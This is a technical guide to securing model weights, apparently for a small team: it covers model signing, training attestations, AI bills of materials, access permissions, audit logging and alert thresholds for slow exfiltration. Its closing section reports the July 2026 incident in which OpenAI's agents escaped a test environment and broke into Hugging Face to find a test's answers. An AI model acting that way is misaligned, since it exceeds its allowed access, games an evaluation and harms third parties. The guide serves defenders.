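The example team records a hash for every file it approves, so it can tell whether `base-7b` has changed since someone checked it. Colleagues or customers who receive the team's fine-tuned version want to know who vouches for the files, and may also want to know how the team made the model. Hashes alone don't show either. A signature proves that the holder of a key or login identity approved those hashes. An attestation is a signed statement about the code, data and base model used to make the fine-tuned version.

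### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature covering a whole release, including the weights, settings and tokeniser. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the release. The reference tool, `model-signing`, uses Sigstore, the service behind PyPI's package attestations.

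Suppose the team wants to sign its fine-tuned model, `team-7b`. Signing takes six steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest.
3. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary key.
5. It enters the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, which returns a proof of the entry.
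6. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one file, `team-7b.sig`.

In simplified form, with shortened hashes, the manifest looks like this:

```
chat_template.jinja   sha256:51e0...
config.json           sha256:c7d4...
model.safetensors     sha256:9f2c...
tokenizer.json        sha256:08ba...
```

The recipient checks the model with one command:

```
model_signing verify team-7b --signature team-7b.sig \
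  --identity "$EXPECTED_SIGNER" \
  --identity_provider "$EXPECTED_PROVIDER"
```

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The recipient must supply the signer's identity and the login provider. hsiangjenli's *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* shows that a model signed through GitHub fails the check if the recipient names Google as the provider.

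The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. A recipient can still verify the model years later because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. The proof that an entry is in the log gives the neighbouring hash at each level, so about 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion entries.

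The log also lets a publisher spot signatures it didn't make, but only if somebody checks the log. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by the certificate authority or the log itself might go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs.

A public log entry reveals the signer's identity, which some organisations won't want for an internal model. They can run a private Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key, kept in a hardware device if necessary. An ordinary key doesn't need a log, but its owner has to protect it for years and tell every recipient if someone steals it. The example team signs from its build system instead of a personal account. The certificate then identifies a repository, workflow file and branch, and that identity stays the same when an employee leaves.

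Signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14.03 GB model in 0.88 seconds and finished signing it after 1.36 seconds. Their machine had 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, and the hashing speed of 16 GB per second suggests that much of the model was already in memory. Reading the same model from a disk at 2 GB per second would take about seven seconds. Verification needs the same hashing but adds only about 6 milliseconds, because it doesn't contact the log.

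The researchers reached that speed by splitting large files into 1 GB chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel and then hashing the list of results. The final hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so a team can't compare the two directly.

### Three attacks on the team's model

The table shows how three altered or malicious versions of `team-7b` fare in each check.

| Attack | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid? | Is the signer the expected one? |
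|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one byte of the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone changes the weights and signs the new version | Yes | Yes | No |
| The real author signs a malicious model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing one byte affects only one of the 7 billion weights, and the model may behave exactly as before. But the file's hash changes completely, so verification fails. An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature.

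An attacker who signs an altered model from a personal account gets a genuine certificate and log entry. The recipient can detect this only by checking the signer's identity against the expected one, obtained from a reliable source. A recipient who copies the expected identity from a description page the attacker wrote will accept the altered model. IBM, which signs its Granite models, publishes the expected signing address and the full verification command.

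Verifying a signature does not catch a malicious model signed by its real author, who may be dishonest or may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders put malicious code into a company's network software before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed the signed update. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite that attack as the reason for Sigstore's creation, but a Sigstore signature made after the tampering would also have been valid. A signature does provide evidence of who published the model. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, expects recipients to lower their trust in anyone who has signed a false claim (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2026).

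An attacker who takes over the author's login also passes all three checks. The short-lived certificate is supposed to limit the damage, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Teams that run their own Sigstore service need to install its security fixes promptly.

### Files that the signature doesn't cover

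Some publishers sign only the weights, so an attacker can change the files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a harmless model comes with an altered wrapper and metadata. Signing a manifest of the whole folder prevents this. The manifest also exposes added files, such as the `None.py` that attackers could use against Diffusers, unless the recipient tells the tool to ignore them.

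Converted copies are a bigger gap in signing. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. The conversion changes every weight file, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove the copy came from the original. To prove that, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

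Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion to make this possible, although the original weights and calibration data seemed to be available for 148 of them. Only 19 listed the llama.cpp release used to make the files, and none listed the compiler or processor type.

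These details matter because processors round differently. Some multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. A tiny difference can change the scale that the converter chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai tested four models with published inputs and reproduced one of eight files by following the model page alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor.

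One compiler flag, `-ffp-contract=off`, removed the difference between processors for all four file types in the main comparison. The flag made the one model tested 0.06% worse at predicting text, which was within the margin of error. The example team uses this flag when it makes its own GGUF file. It records the llama.cpp release, the compiler and each tensor's number format, and signs the GGUF file separately.

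### Recording how a training run produced a checkpoint

Six months after a release, the team may learn that one of its datasets was poisoned. It then needs to know which models were trained on that dataset, and file names and people's memories are unreliable evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training job should record. The team's record follows that list and adds the base model and any earlier checkpoint.

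| Item | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Output | SHA-256 hash of every file in the checkpoint |
| Base model | `examplelab/base-7b`, its commit and the hashes of the approved files |
| Earlier checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from which the job resumed, if any |
| Code and settings | Commit of the training script, learning rate, batch size and random seeds |
| Data | Hash of a list of all data files with their own hashes, and the sampling rules |
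| Environment | Hash of the container image, type of GPU and driver version |
| Run | Start and end times, and the hash of the training log |

The entry for the earlier checkpoint links the records into a chain. If a job crashes twice, an auditor can follow the final model back through both restarts to `base-7b`. If a record is missing, the team can't rule out that someone swapped a checkpoint.

How far anyone can trust such a record depends on what wrote it. SLSA, the framework for grading build processes, has three levels that require progressively stronger protection:

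- Build Level 1 requires a record of how someone built the file. Anyone who can edit the record can forge it.
- Build Level 2 requires a build service on dedicated machines, not a developer's laptop, to create and sign the record.
- Build Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing key away from the code it is building.

A training script that writes and signs its own record reaches only Level 1, because a malicious library in the same process could falsify the record. The team therefore uses a separate control service, which starts the job, hashes the inputs before training and the outputs afterwards, and signs the record with a key that the job can't read. This is close to Level 2. For Level 3, the team would also have to prevent one job from affecting the next through shared caches or leftover files, which is hard on a single shared GPU server.

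SLSA's levels are useful for a training pipeline but incomplete. Tan and colleagues point out that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where a model's data came from, so a team could reach Level 3 with a vague description of its dataset. The levels also grade the process rather than the result, which is why malicious TanStack packages could have valid Level 3 attestations.

### Why outsiders can rarely repeat a training run

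Anyone with the source code for ordinary software can rebuild the program and compare the result byte by byte. Liu and Tsai report that this works for over 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a Linux distribution. The same check rarely works for training because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format can't represent 100,000,001, while subtracting first gives 1.

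A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or types of GPU, which can slightly change the result. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference can grow over thousands of steps. Training libraries have settings that fix the order, but these often slow training and don't guarantee the same result on different hardware or software versions.

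Liu and Tsai found such differences even without any training. Using the stated software release, they ran a finished model on a published text to recompute the model's calibration statistics. None of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly. The median difference was only about 0.005%, but quantising the model with the new statistics changed 141 of its 335 tensors.

A recipient therefore usually has to trust the service that signed a training record. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an alternative for checking the contents of a training set. The developer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the set and can later prove that a particular document is or isn't in it without revealing the rest. However, this doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that set and nothing else. Cryptographic proofs of the training itself exist for small models, but the researchers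 found none efficient enough to be practical for large ones.

When there are no records, the weights can provide some evidence of a model's origin. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' designs, tokenisers and weights to assess whether they share an origin, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Some of the patterns it uses survive fine-tuning. A team could use it to test a publisher's claim to have trained a model from scratch, but not to find out what data the publisher used.

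### An AI bill of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that other programs can read. For a model, it names the base model, datasets, licence and hashes. Two formats are in common use, CycloneDX and SPDX. Here is a short CycloneDX entry for `team-7b`, with invented details and shortened hashes:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
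    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "team-7b",
      "version": "2026-12-01",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
      "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
      "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "examplelab/base-7b",
        "version": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567"
      }]},
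      "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-generation",
        "datasets": [{"ref": "support-tickets-v3"}]
      }}
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "support-tickets-v3",
      "name": "support-tickets",
      "version": "3",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e41b..."}]
    }
  ]
}
```

SPDX 3.0 and later can hold the same facts, but stores the model and the dataset as separate elements linked by a `trainedOn` relationship. Generating the list automatically from the training record matters more than the choice of format, because a list typed by hand soon goes out of date.

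Anyone can write a false bill of materials, so the team signs it together with the model. A signed bill still contains only the publisher's claims, but programs can act on them. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that read a signed model's CycloneDX file and rejected the model because of its licence. Tan and colleagues propose a similar gate that also checks the file format, scan results and signatures, and quarantines any model with too little evidence. They haven't yet published measurements of how well it works.

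### Who signs models, and whether anyone checks

Few publishers used the older method, in which the owner of a Hugging Face repository signs each commit with a personal key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI offered a similar option for packages but dropped it in 2023, partly because few people used it and users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

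NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF standard to sign the models in its NGC catalogue, and IBM uses it to sign Granite models. HiddenLayer, which helped to write the standard, says that Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting it. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported in July that checking these signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual.

Nobody seems to have published a count of verified downloads. DepScope's *model-signing*, an automated package report, lists 1,584 weekly downloads for the reference tool. This is at best a rough indication of how often models are verified, because one installation can verify many models and other programs can check the same signatures. But it is a tiny number for a hub with billions of model downloads a month. PyPI still lists the tool as alpha software.

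In *Signing is for the bad days*, Andrew Nesbitt (2026), who writes about package managers, argues that signatures are valuable when someone compromises a build server or replaces a file on a mirror. He concedes that they add almost nothing visible on a normal day, and critics can reasonably ask what they add if hardly anyone checks them. Nesbitt often hears that an encrypted connection and a lock file with hashes are enough. He replies that a hash can't show whether the file was the right one when someone recorded the hash.

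This answer is convincing for recipients who verify signatures automatically. A signature that nobody checks does not stop an attack, but it can help afterwards. The publisher can find unexpected entries in the log, and investigators can tell altered copies from genuine ones, as they did with the Ultralytics releases. Both require the publisher to have signed before the attack, but signing takes only a few seconds per release.

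Signing would be much more useful if hubs and servers checked signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could verify signatures on upload and show users the result. They also suggest that the hub's own login could serve as the signing identity. This would be convenient, but an attacker who took over a publisher's hub account might then be able to sign models as well as upload them, so a separate login for signing is safer. For servers, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies a model before the container using it starts. The add-on covers only workloads with a certain label, so an administrator has to make sure that nobody can leave the label off.

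The example team both signs and verifies its own models, so it doesn't have to wait for hubs. Its deployment script runs the verification command with the build system's identity hard-coded, and stops if the command fails. The control service does the same before it resumes training from a checkpoint. For outside models, the team verifies the signature if there is one. Most have none, and for those it relies on the publisher's own website, a fixed commit and the hashes it recorded on arrival.

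## Limiting and recording access to weights, data and training jobs

A signature exposes an altered copy of `team-7b`, but it doesn't stop a thief from using an unaltered one. So the team limits who can read, change and copy its files, and keeps access logs of which identity did what to which file, when and from where. It sets the permissions first because a log only records what the system allowed or refused. If 12 developers and a training job shared one key, every entry would show the same identity, and nobody could tell from the log who had copied the weights.

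### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Each developer has a personal account, and each automated job has its own identity. The team divides its storage into four buckets and gives each identity only the rights it needs. In the table, "add" means creating new files without changing existing ones.

| Identity | Base models | Training data | Checkpoints | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
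| Developer | Read | Read | None | Only with approval |
| Import job | Add | Add | None | None |
| Training job | Read | Read | Read and add | None |
| Control service | Read | Read | Read | None |
| Release job | None | None | Read | Add |

On many storage services, permission to write a file includes permission to overwrite one. The team therefore turns on versioning, which keeps the earlier copy, and gives no job the right to delete old versions. With these limits, a key stolen from a developer's laptop can't open the checkpoint bucket, and a hijacked training job can add a bad checkpoint but can't destroy the good ones. Training jobs also can't clear out their own old checkpoints, which take up 2.9 TB after a week at one 70 GB checkpoint every four hours. The storage service deletes them instead, under a rule that only administrators can change.

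A permanent key works until somebody revokes it. The key used in LiteLLM's October compromise had been public since May. The team's jobs use credentials that expire after an hour and renew automatically, while its developers have to log in again when theirs expire. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes the same one-hour limit for privileged cloud accounts.

Expiry doesn't stop malicious code inside the training job, which can keep requesting new credentials. It also gives a thief up to an hour to use a stolen credential. The team therefore configures its buckets to refuse requests from outside its own network, even with a valid credential. Anthropic's report also lists this control, which is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines.

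### A second person's approval

Some people occasionally need to copy weights out of the team's storage, for example to deliver them to a customer. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a tier of protection for its more capable models, an employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a similar system, in which several people approve access to storage that holds weights.

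The example team delivers `team-7b` in four steps:

1. A developer requests the copy, giving the signed manifest, the destination and the reason.
2. A second developer checks the request and approves it with a hardware key.
3. The release job copies only the files in the manifest, and only to that destination.
4. The permission expires after an hour.

The weights never pass through a laptop. Anyone who could change the permission rules could skip these steps, so changing the rules also takes two people. Two developers acting together could still steal the model, and an approver who approves requests without reading them adds little protection. But a team that sends weights out once a month can realistically expect someone to read each request.

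### Limiting outgoing traffic

The GPU server blocks all outgoing traffic except to the team's buckets, its experiment tracker, and its own time and DNS servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

Malicious code can still send data out through permitted destinations. Customers of a cloud storage service often share the same network address, so the code could upload the weights to an attacker's bucket on the same service. The team therefore has to restrict the bucket as well as the address, and Anthropic's February report describes a control of this kind. The fake `torchtriton` package hid stolen files in DNS queries, so the team's DNS server answers only for names on the list of permitted destinations.

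Anthropic also limits the speed of outgoing traffic. Because weights are large, a slow transfer gives defenders more time to notice. At 1 megabit per second, copying a 2 TB model would take 185 days. Copying the team's 14 GB model would take 31 hours, or less than eight if an attacker first quantised it to four bits per weight. Speed limits therefore protect small models much less. The team also can't apply such a limit to the connection between the server and its own buckets, because transferring one 70 GB checkpoint would take six and a half days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025.

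### What to record

No single log covers a whole training run. For example, a storage log shows that a job read the weights, but not whether it then sent them elsewhere.

| Source | What to record |
|---|---|
| Storage | Every read, write, deletion and refused request, with the file's version |
| Identities | Logins, new accounts and keys, changes to permissions, approvals |
| Training jobs | Who started the job, the commit of the code, and the hashes of the container image and data list |
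| Code | Commits, reviews and changes to the build configuration |
| Model hub | The repository, commit, file names and hashes of each download |
| Network | Destination, amount of data, start and end of each connection, and blocked attempts |

A useful entry has the time, the identity, the action, the exact object, the source address and the result. It also needs something that links it to entries in other logs. Here is an invented storage entry, in simplified form:

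```
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T02:14:07Z",
  "identity": "training-job/run-0412",
  "action": "read",
  "object": "checkpoints/run-0411/step-8000/model.safetensors",
  "version": "b71f...",
  "bytes": 14000000000,
  "source": "10.0.4.12",
  "result": "allowed",
  "request_id": "7c1e..."
}
```

The control service puts the run number into the job's temporary credential, so the number appears in every storage log entry. An investigator can look up `run-0412` in the job log and find the developer who started it and the code it ran. The file version matters because someone may have replaced the file since. Without the result field, a refused attempt would look like a successful read.

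### File reads that standard logs leave out

The three largest cloud providers don't record who opens a customer's files by default, though many teams assume they do. On AWS, the logging service CloudTrail classes reading, writing and deleting files in S3 storage as "data events". According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail logs these only if the customer turns them on, at extra cost. Even then, according to AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history?*, they don't appear on CloudTrail's Event history page. The customer has to query the logs separately, so an auditor who looks only at that page could wrongly conclude that nobody had read the weights.

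Data Access audit logs are off by default for all Google Cloud services except some BigQuery ones, according to Google's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. For Cloud Storage, these logs cover writes to files as well as reads (Google's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*). Azure Blob Storage stores no such logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, where reads, writes and deletions are separate categories (Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*). One customer discussed on Microsoft's support forum had logs of reads and writes but not of deletions. The example team tests its settings by reading, writing and deleting a dummy file, then checking the logs for all three entries.

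Hugging Face offers less logging to organisations that keep private models there. Its audit logs, available on the paid Team and Enterprise plans, record changes to membership, access tokens and repository settings. The full list of logged events in *Audit Logs* does not include file downloads or commits, though commits appear in a repository's Git history. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows how many bytes each member downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories or files.

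Organisations on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can buy a log of individual requests for their own models and datasets. According to the company's *Publisher Analytics*, the log identifies logged-in users only by an irreversible hash. An investigator could see that one account had fetched every model, but not whose account it was. The example team keeps its weights elsewhere and downloads outside models only through its import job, which writes its own log entry for each file.

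### Too many entries

Suppose the team trains an image model on 1 million photographs, stored as separate files. Training usually goes through the data several times. Three passes produce 3 million read events, or about 3 GB of logs at 1 kB per entry. If the team packs the photographs into 1,000 files, three passes produce 3,000 events and about 3 MB of logs. Programs sometimes fetch a large file in pieces, each of which may count as a separate read, but even ten pieces per file would produce only 30,000 events.

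Packing also speeds up reading from many storage services, but each log entry then covers 1,000 photographs, so nobody can tell which of them a person looked at. This matters if the photographs show customers.

If packing isn't practical, the team has three ways to log the training run:

| Method | Entries for the photographs | Chance of recording a single read of the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
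| Log everything | 3 million | 100% | Higher charges and slower searches |
| Log weights in full and data in summary | One per hour | 100% | Can't show who read a particular photograph |
| Keep a random 1% of entries | About 30,000 | 1% | Misses most rare events |

Logging a 1% sample of reads is enough to detect bulk copying of the photographs, because someone who read just 1,000 of them would almost certainly appear in the sample. But a thief can take `team-7b` by reading four files, and the sample would include at least one of those reads only about 4% of the time. The team therefore needs to log every read of the weights, even if it only samples reads of the data.

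For most image projects, the middle option is best. On AWS, event selectors let a customer choose which resources to log (AWS). The team would log every read of the weights and every write or deletion in both buckets, since a write to the training data could poison the model. The hourly summary should use the storage service's count of requests and bytes, because a hijacked job could falsify its own count. The text data for `team-7b` is already in packed files, so the team logs everything there.

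### Protecting the logs

An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence. The team therefore sends its logs to a separate cloud account, where the training administrators can't change them. Default settings don't always provide this separation. Microsoft Azure doesn't allow a storage account to store its own logs, but only because each log entry would then create another. A second storage account under the same administrators would meet this rule, but anyone with their access could still edit the logs.

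The log account uses write-once storage. In its strictest setting, the storage service prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. An intruder could still turn off future logging, so the identity log has to include changes to the logging settings.

Investigators compare log entries from different machines, and wrong clocks can put events in the wrong order. If the GPU server's clock is five minutes fast, a job that starts at 02:10 and reads the weights at 02:11 will seem to have started at 02:15, four minutes after the read. The team's machines all set their clocks from the same source, and their logs use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

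The team keeps its logs for 13 months. Hugging Face keeps its download figures for 90 days, which would have been too short in a case like LiteLLM's, because in late October the records would have gone back only to late July, about two months after someone exposed the key. Cloud customers usually have to set the period themselves, for example with a rule that deletes old log files from an S3 bucket (AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*).

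If a job logs an access key or a customer's email address by mistake, write-once storage prevents the team from deleting it until the long retention period ends. Jobs therefore record the names of environment variables but not their values, and remove temporary credentials from download links. Support ticket files use numbers instead of customers' names. The logs still contain developers' working hours and network addresses, so only two people can read them.

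### What the laboratories say about protecting weights

Developers of the most capable models face stronger attackers than the example team does. People often describe these developers' defences using the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined in RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report also identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders. An organisation at SL5 could resist a state that had made it a priority target.

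Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have a narrower aim than SL3 in one respect. They are meant to stop most criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders with little access, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. The February 2026 report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes the people who use the two-person approval system, so Anthropic doesn't claim the system would stop a determined insider among them. But Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, including protection against insiders, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

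In August 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and had required internal services to verify each other's identity. Its records are still incomplete, and its October 2026 roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development activity. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

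The roadmap also describes prototypes of working environments cut off from outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that such isolation was feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. So far it has mostly tested how much isolation slows its work, and has put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

OpenAI's public statements are less specific. In a 2025 document for governments, OpenAI promised to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and said that nobody would get access without its direct approval. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume one by one under stricter controls, at what it called great cost to its research. The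 pause was a response to attacks by its own models, but blocking their internet access also makes it harder for an outsider to take weights out.

Outsiders have checked only some of these claims, and most of the evidence for those checks comes from the laboratories.

| Claim | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's general security management meets recognised standards | Yes. The company reports certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 |
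| Anthropic's ASL-3 controls are well designed | Partly. The company says outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested improvements |
| Anthropic's approvals and egress limits would stop or expose a theft | No published test. The company says it hires outside experts to simulate attacks |
| OpenAI oversees and approves everyone with access to its models | No published check |

An outside review of a safety report may not cover the security of the weights. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the part of Anthropic's February report about the risks of AI systems automating research. Security certificates are also broader than developers' claims about protecting weights, so a customer who relies on one should ask for the underlying audit report and check whether it covers the systems that store the weights.

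## Reviewing access logs and tracing a compromise

The example team logs every read of its weights, but the logs help only if a person or a program checks them. The team has no security staff to watch logs all day, so it relies on automatic alerts for urgent events, spends half an hour a week reviewing rare events, and checks every three months that people and jobs still need their permissions.

### The team's review routine

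One developer is on duty for alerts each week. In the table, "call" means the duty phone rings at any hour.

| Event | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads a checkpoint or release without a matching approval | Normally only jobs read these files | Call |
| A job's credential appears at an address outside the team's network | Someone has probably stolen it | Call |
| The GPU server tries to reach a new destination | Malware often has to contact its operator | Call |
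| A checkpoint's hash differs from the control service's record | Someone may have replaced the weights | Stop the job, then call |
| No storage log entries arrive for 15 minutes | Logging has failed, or someone has turned it off | Call |
| Someone changes a permission or logging setting without approval | An intruder may be preparing the next step | Call |
| Anyone uses a decoy key | Nobody has a legitimate reason to | Call |
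| One identity has more than 20 refused requests in an hour | Someone may be testing what it can reach | Look the same day; call if the count passes 200 |

Storage can be idle at night, so a gap in the log doesn't always mean something is wrong. The control service therefore reads a small test file every five minutes. If those reads stop appearing, the log is incomplete.

A decoy key looks like a real storage key but gives access to nothing. The team leaves a different one on each laptop and on the GPU server, so an alert also shows which machine the thief searched. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends decoys against AI agents in particular, because agents can't easily tell them from working credentials.

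The rule about refused requests covers failed attempts, which many teams ignore. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a filter blocked repeated attempts over several days, but nobody reacted and the intruder found another way in, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. Kaspersky also recommends short-lived, single-use keys for registering new devices, because one key registered 181 devices at Hugging Face without setting off an alarm.

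For the weekly review, a query lists every combination of identity, action and bucket that occurred fewer than three times in the past 90 days. A typical result might show that a developer read the training data once, on a Sunday. The reviewer asks the developer about it. The reviewer also compares the week's approvals with the copies that left the release bucket.

Every three months, the team lists each permission with the date of its last use. It removes any permission unused for 90 days, unless the owner gives a reason to keep it. Automated jobs need this check as much as people do. Kaspersky warns that excessive privileges are most common in the identities of servers and applications.

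The team also tests the alerts. Once a quarter, someone uses a decoy key at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday night, and measures how long the person on duty takes to respond.

### Catching a slow theft

Suppose a thief has control of the GPU server and copies the team's 14 GB model out over 24 hours, or about 583 MB an hour. An alert set at 1 GB an hour would not go off, but the copy would exceed a daily limit of 5 GB.

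The daily limit should cover the previous 24 hours, not the calendar day. If the copying starts at 16:00, a calendar-day counter reaches 4.7 GB by midnight and resets to zero. The alert comes at 08:34 the next morning, when 9.7 GB has been copied. A rolling total would have triggered the alert at 00:34, after 5 GB.

A thief could stay under 5 GB a day and finish in three days. A thief who first quantised the weights to four bits would have about 3.5 GB to copy and could finish in one. The team therefore bases its limits on normal traffic instead of the size of the model. Apart from transfers to its own buckets, the server usually sends about 50 MB a day, nearly all of it to the experiment tracker. The team can therefore set limits of 500 MB a day and 3 GB over 30 days.

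| Theft | 1 GB an hour | 5 GB a day | 500 MB a day | 3 GB in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB in 24 hours | No alert | After 8.6 hours | After 51 minutes | After 5.1 hours |
| 14 GB in 3 days | No alert | No alert | After 2.6 hours | After 15 hours |
| 3.5 GB in 24 hours | No alert | No alert | After 3.4 hours | After 21 hours |
| 3.5 GB in 9 days | No alert | No alert | No alert | After 7.7 days |

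These times count only the stolen data, so normal traffic would trigger the alerts sooner. In the last case, most of the model would still have left before anyone knew. A thief who spread the same 3.5 GB over three months could stay under all four limits, even with normal traffic included. This is one reason to restrict destinations as well as volume.

### How many false alarms to expect

The team also runs a daily check that compares each developer's activity with that person's usual pattern. If the check wrongly flags an account 1% of the time, 12 accounts produce 12 × 365 × 0.01, or about 44 false alarms a year. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 11 hours a year, which the team has time for.

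Ten such checks would produce about 440 false alarms a year, more than one a day, and people would soon stop reading them closely. A company with 5,000 accounts would get 50 false alarms a day from a single check. It would need a more precise rule, or a program that combines several weak signals before it alerts anyone.

Combining signals can sharply reduce false alarms. If two checks each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same account on the same day about once every two years. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because the errors are often related. For example, a developer with a deadline may both work at night and download more data than usual.

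### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that use software tools on their own, escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The table lists the main events for the defenders, in UTC, from OpenAI's technical report and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

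| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring detects scanning inside its research network; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised package server offline |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine reveals secrets to the agents for the first time |
| 11 July, 22:43 | The agents have administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters |
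| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, which agrees with the company's estimate of roughly two and a half days, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. 11 July was a Saturday, and the agents went from the first secrets to administrator access in 18 hours, so a team that looked at its alerts on Monday morning would have been far too late.

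Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. noze writes that nobody connected the signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's account is more reliable on this point because the company operates the system. Anzenna, a security company that studied Hugging Face's later timeline, also reports that the software combined the signals correctly. The software then failed to rate the alert as serious enough to call anyone.

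Hugging Face hasn't published the time of that alert, so outsiders can't calculate how long the mistake delayed its response. The company says it has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour the agents showed. That is plausible, but Hugging Face's difficulty was getting a person to act on an alert.

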